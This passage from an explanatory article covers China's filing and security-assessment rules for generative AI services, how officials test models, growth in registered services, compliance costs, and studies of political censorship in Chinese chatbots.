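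The Financial Times described such a review from the developers' side on 17 July 2024, in a report by Ryan McMorrow and Tina Hu that Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes at length. People involved told the newspaper that the CAC had put ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and 01.AI through a mandatory review. Officials asked each model batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said a special CAC team had carried out the audit in a conference room at the company's office. The company failed the first time for no clear reason and asked its peers for advice. "It takes a bit of guessing and adjusting," the employee said. The company passed on its second attempt, but the process took months.

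NBC Chicago and The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* summarised the Financial Times report, so they do not confirm it independently. NBC Chicago added that local CAC officials do the testing, and The Decoder added that the review also covers training data. Bit Wise's interviews, which predate the report, are better support because they describe the same repeated testing and focus on content.

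The newspaper reported that models should not reject more than 5% of the questions put to them, but the limit applies only to questions that a model *should* answer. Some companies had their chatbots refuse all questions about Xi, according to Language Log's post. This may meet the standard if few of the questions a model should answer mention him, but refusing to discuss Chinese politics in general would quickly use up the 15 permitted refusals.

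Once the authorities accept the filing, the provincial office announces it and the central CAC adds it to a national list, which had 1,245 services by the end of October 2026. The company must show the model's name and filing number prominently in its app or on the product's details page. It must also repeat its own assessment after an "important" update, a term the standard does not define. According to Yin and colleagues, a company that launches without filing risks having the CAC take down its service, especially if it has many users or generates illegal content.

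### Registration or licence

The CAC calls the procedure a filing, but scholars disagree about whether that description is accurate. Bit Wise quotes a version of Zhang's article in which lawyers observe that many AI firms need only register their security assessments with local CAC offices "instead of obtaining a license". Sheehan describes something closer to licensing, because regulators withheld acceptance until satisfied that a model was safe. If the lawyers are right, the government mainly collects information about chatbots, whereas on Sheehan's account it decides which ones the public may use.

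The disagreement is smaller than these two passages suggest. In an earlier version of the article, Zhang calls the assessment a "licensing requirement" and says China was the only country to have one for such services. The later passage reports what lawyers had noticed while the procedure was still changing.

For a company with its own model, the evidence supports Sheehan's view. Bit Wise concluded that officials get access before launch and can keep a product offline if they are dissatisfied. One lawyer said that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company can always adjust its model and try again. But the company has no approved product until it succeeds, and the CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many companies are still trying.

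There is a legal reason for the milder word. Article 23 of the Interim Measures requires providers to obtain a permit where a law or administrative regulation calls for one. The measures are a departmental rule, which is neither of these, and they do not create a permit of their own. A company may therefore never receive a formal refusal that it could challenge.

Nunlist does not appear to have commented publicly on security assessments or filings. His firm, Trivium China, has followed TC260's work, for example in *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), a subscriber-only note on emergency procedures for generative AI services that has no named author.

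Zhang's description fits the simpler route for apps that call a model that has already completed its filing. In August 2024, CAC head Zhuang Rongwen promised to streamline the model filing and reduce its cost to companies, and a lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was struggling with the number of applications. In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 apps through the simpler route, and 133 services completed the full filing.

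## Did the rules hold Chinese developers back?

In April 2023, Trivium China advertised Nunlist and Schaefer's talk by suggesting that the draft rules could wreck generative AI in China. On 31 August, sixteen days after the softened Interim Measures took effect, Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public, and Baichuan and Zhipu AI put their own chatbots online, according to Deutsche Welle's *China: Tech giant Baidu leads rollout of AI chatbots* (2023). Baidu's shares rose 3.2% in Hong Kong that day. Chief executive Robin Li said "massive" feedback from users would help the company improve the app quickly.

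The next day, Trivium China's *Release the chatbots!* (2023) added SenseTime and MiniMax to the list and said "we're finally about to find out" whether Chinese generative AI could compete with ChatGPT. The note has no named author, and no public source records a later judgement by Nunlist on how the rules affected Chinese developers.

ChatGPT had been out for nine months by then. Chinese developers lost months of learning from users, but the wait probably hurt them less than it would have in an open market. Officials had kept their strongest rival out, so most of their future customers could not easily go elsewhere in the meantime. Zhang records that by February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, and that Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store shortly before the measures took effect.

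### Growth in registered services

In Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, Schaefer used the CAC's public records to measure the industry. She counted 3,739 tools registered by April 2025, of which 3,234 were deep synthesis algorithms and 505 were generative AI services. The CAC was approving about 250 to 300 more each month. She estimated that about 2,000 companies were offering generative AI to the public.

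Many of these tools were simple, such as software that makes product pictures for online shops. Schaefer treated enterprise tools with a programming interface as a rough sign of more advanced work, and found 1,104 of them, from about 650 companies. The term "large model" appeared in 971 records, but she suspected most of these described lightly adjusted copies of models such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. Alibaba had 66 registrations and DeepSeek only three, so the number of registrations is a poor measure of quality.

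The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) counts only services that have completed the model filing, so its figures are not comparable with Schaefer's total. Its count was 190 in August 2024, according to Bit Wise, and 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC reported 1,245 for the end of October 2026, along with 955 apps that use a model already on the list. New filings averaged about 50 a month in 2026, up from 37 in 2025.

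New services have therefore kept appearing despite the approval requirement, but the lists cannot show how many more there would have been under lighter rules. Foreign companies are almost absent from the lists. Schaefer found 13 multinationals with 19 registrations between them, mostly for features such as IKEA's shopping assistant. She blamed the low numbers on regulatory and technical barriers as well as geopolitical risk.

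### What compliance cost

The tests slowed the release of Chinese models at first, according to *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026). Some companies waited several months for an answer. Others looked at the requirements and moved from generative AI to industrial applications, much as Schaefer had predicted in April 2023.

According to Bit Wise, the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models, of which only about 45% had registered. The rest were not necessarily stuck in the queue, since academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public.

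The wait has since become shorter, at least in the capital, where Beijing government officials said at a February 2026 press conference that filing took two months on average. They credited one-on-one guidance for applicants, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Two months is still a long time for a start-up with one product and little cash.

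Qi made the broadest case that the rules would do damage in *AI in Chains*, a late 2023 ChinaTalk article. Qi thought large companies could handle the paperwork, but that at small ones it would take staff away from fixing bugs and preparing new versions. Chinese developers commonly hired outside firms to label their training data, and that year's draft standard would require the developers themselves to train, test and certify the labellers. Qi did not estimate the cost of any of this.

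Qi also expected the rules to discourage users. Providers must report users who use a chatbot illegally, and people unsure what counts as harmful might avoid chatbots. Qi feared that these users would turn to foreign services, leaving Chinese developers with less revenue and feedback. Later evidence doesn't support this prediction. DeepSeek alone claims more than 600 million users, according to Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI*.

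The claim that censorship makes the models themselves worse is harder to check. Qi reasoned that filtering training data for political content narrows the range of text, and that a model trained on it will be less capable. Researchers have since measured which topics Chinese models refuse to discuss, which is easier to observe than gaps in what they learned.

### Censorship in the finished models

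Reporters Without Borders tested DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. None gave any information about Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in detention in 2017. When the testers asked DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates, several scientists' names appeared, but the whole answer vanished as soon as Liu's name began to appear. The most likely explanation is a separate filter that checks the text as the model produces it.

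In tests by a group that campaigns for press freedom, DeepSeek refused to answer most often. Ernie and Qwen gave longer answers, some of them misleading, and Qwen described reports of camps for Uyghurs as "baseless speculation". Asking in English, French or Japanese made almost no difference. The group did not give refusal rates or report testing any foreign chatbots for comparison.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) compared Chinese models with foreign ones on 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused substantially more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so Pan and Xu concluded that differences in technology and markets could not fully explain it. They caution that their study does not prove regulation was the cause.

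In the September 2026 preprint *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues gave ten models the same political requests, changing only whether the activity was set in China, a foreign country or a fictional one. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse a request when it was set in China. General caution about politics would have produced similar refusal rates in every setting.

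Liu and colleagues also varied whether a request criticised the government and whether it could help people act together. The second factor mattered more. Chinese models were more likely to refuse to help mobilise people, even when the event was peaceful and supported the government. This closely matches the concern with "social mobilisation capacity" in the CAC's rules, but the study's design cannot separate the effect of those rules from the effects of training data or a company's own choices.

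Liu and colleagues found the gap between Chinese and foreign settings even in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that runs its own copy avoids any filter on the developer's service, but not the refusals trained into the model.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others. Refusal rates need careful interpretation, though, because some of the apparent refusals were only statements that the model had no information about the person.

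For most commercial uses, probably only the narrower gap on less sensitive questions matters. A company that uses a model to write code or sort invoices will rarely see it refuse for political reasons, but a publisher or a history teacher often will. None of these studies tested Qi's claim that filtered training data makes a model worse at unrelated tasks.

### Reasons to think the burden was light

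The Interim Measures do not apply to research or internal use. A company could therefore train and test its next model while the previous one was waiting for approval, so the delay affected sales more than research. Bit Wise also suggested that some companies waiting for approval might launch first abroad, where the measures do not apply.

Enforcement has been uneven. In December 2025, Chongqing's internet regulator found that an AI platform had failed to set up the required content moderation and that its chat function had generated banned material. The penalties included a formal warning and a deadline to fix the problems, according to MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025).

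The following July, the CAC announced that the first phase of a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly AI bulletin of the law firm Merits & Tree. Thousands of developers had evidently been able to violate them until then, but the campaign shows that this tolerance can end suddenly. According to a newspaper report carried by the digital newsstand Magzter, the authorities said they had removed 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content in three months, but people familiar with the government's thinking said it did not want to regulate too much, for fear of stifling innovation.

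Zhang goes further and argues that the rules helped the industry. She draws on the legal scholar Richard McAdams, who holds that a law can change behaviour without penalties by signalling what is expected and helping people coordinate. On her reading, the Interim Measures gave the public little protection but signalled to companies, investors and local officials that Beijing wanted AI to grow. The state also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to be strict. She thought this leniency might give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, at the risk of serious accidents later.

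Abiri and Huang (2023), in *A Red Flag?*, by contrast, interpreted the same measures as a deliberate decision to slow generative AI down, mainly for domestic political reasons. They welcomed the decision because it might ease an international race. Events since then fit Zhang's view better. A government that wanted a slowdown would be unlikely to have approved 446 services in 2025 and then helped applicants through the process faster. Still, "lenient" doesn't fit well with a system in which officials test a model with questions before the public may use it.

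### Where Chinese models stand in 2026

When the measures took effect, China's best models were far behind their American competitors and seemed likely to fall further back, according to Sheehan. Instead they largely caught up, and in early 2025 DeepSeek's success wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off American technology stocks. By June 2026, American companies had regained some of their advantage, as the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Mythos model showed. Sheehan attributes this recovery to the American companies' greater capital and computing power.

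This record makes it unlikely that the final rules crippled Chinese AI, but China might have caught up sooner without them. Their effect is hard to measure because they applied to all Chinese companies at the same time, leaving no comparable group without them, and much else changed in the same years. Sheehan, who calls China's AI rules the most burdensome in the world, does not think they caused its progress. He gives more weight to capital, computing power and research talent, and notes that China produces more top researchers than any other country. The German think tank MERICS also credits China's close ties to global open-source communities and its protected home market. American export controls hindered Chinese developers by limiting their access to advanced chips. The April draft never took effect, so the later success of Chinese models cannot show what would have happened if developers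 had been required to guarantee that their training data was true.

### The 2026 rules on human-like AI

The CAC has kept adding rules. Its December 2025 draft on human-like AI services would have made providers tell users at login, and again every two hours, that they were dealing with an AI, according to Scientific American's *China’s Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone*. The draft would also have banned content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and required security reviews. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, warned that it could impose significant new compliance burdens on makers of companions and chatbots.

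The final rules of April 2026 bar providers from giving records of users' conversations to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). They took effect in July. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported that only one of the 133 services that completed the model filing in September and October was a human-like service. That period is too short to judge whether the new rules are deterring developers.

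On 3 June 2026, the CAC's legal bureau published an explanation of these rules. Trivium China's unsigned note *CAC pursues “small, fast, flexible” approach to AI regulation* (2026) highlights the bureau's renewed insistence on the approach named in the title. Sheehan explains the phrase as a preference for narrow rules that officials can issue quickly, borrowing tools from earlier rules and leaving details to technical standards that companies help write. He also thinks regulators have learned enough about the technology from years of meetings with developers to make enforcement more reasonable.

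Developers benefit because each new rule includes some requirements they already know how to meet, such as a security assessment. But the duties accumulate, and a companion app may now have to comply with the rules on deep synthesis, generative AI, labelling and human-like services at once. China may combine some of these duties in a single statute. In July 2026, according to Merits & Tree, the National Development and Reform Commission called for faster work on a general AI law.
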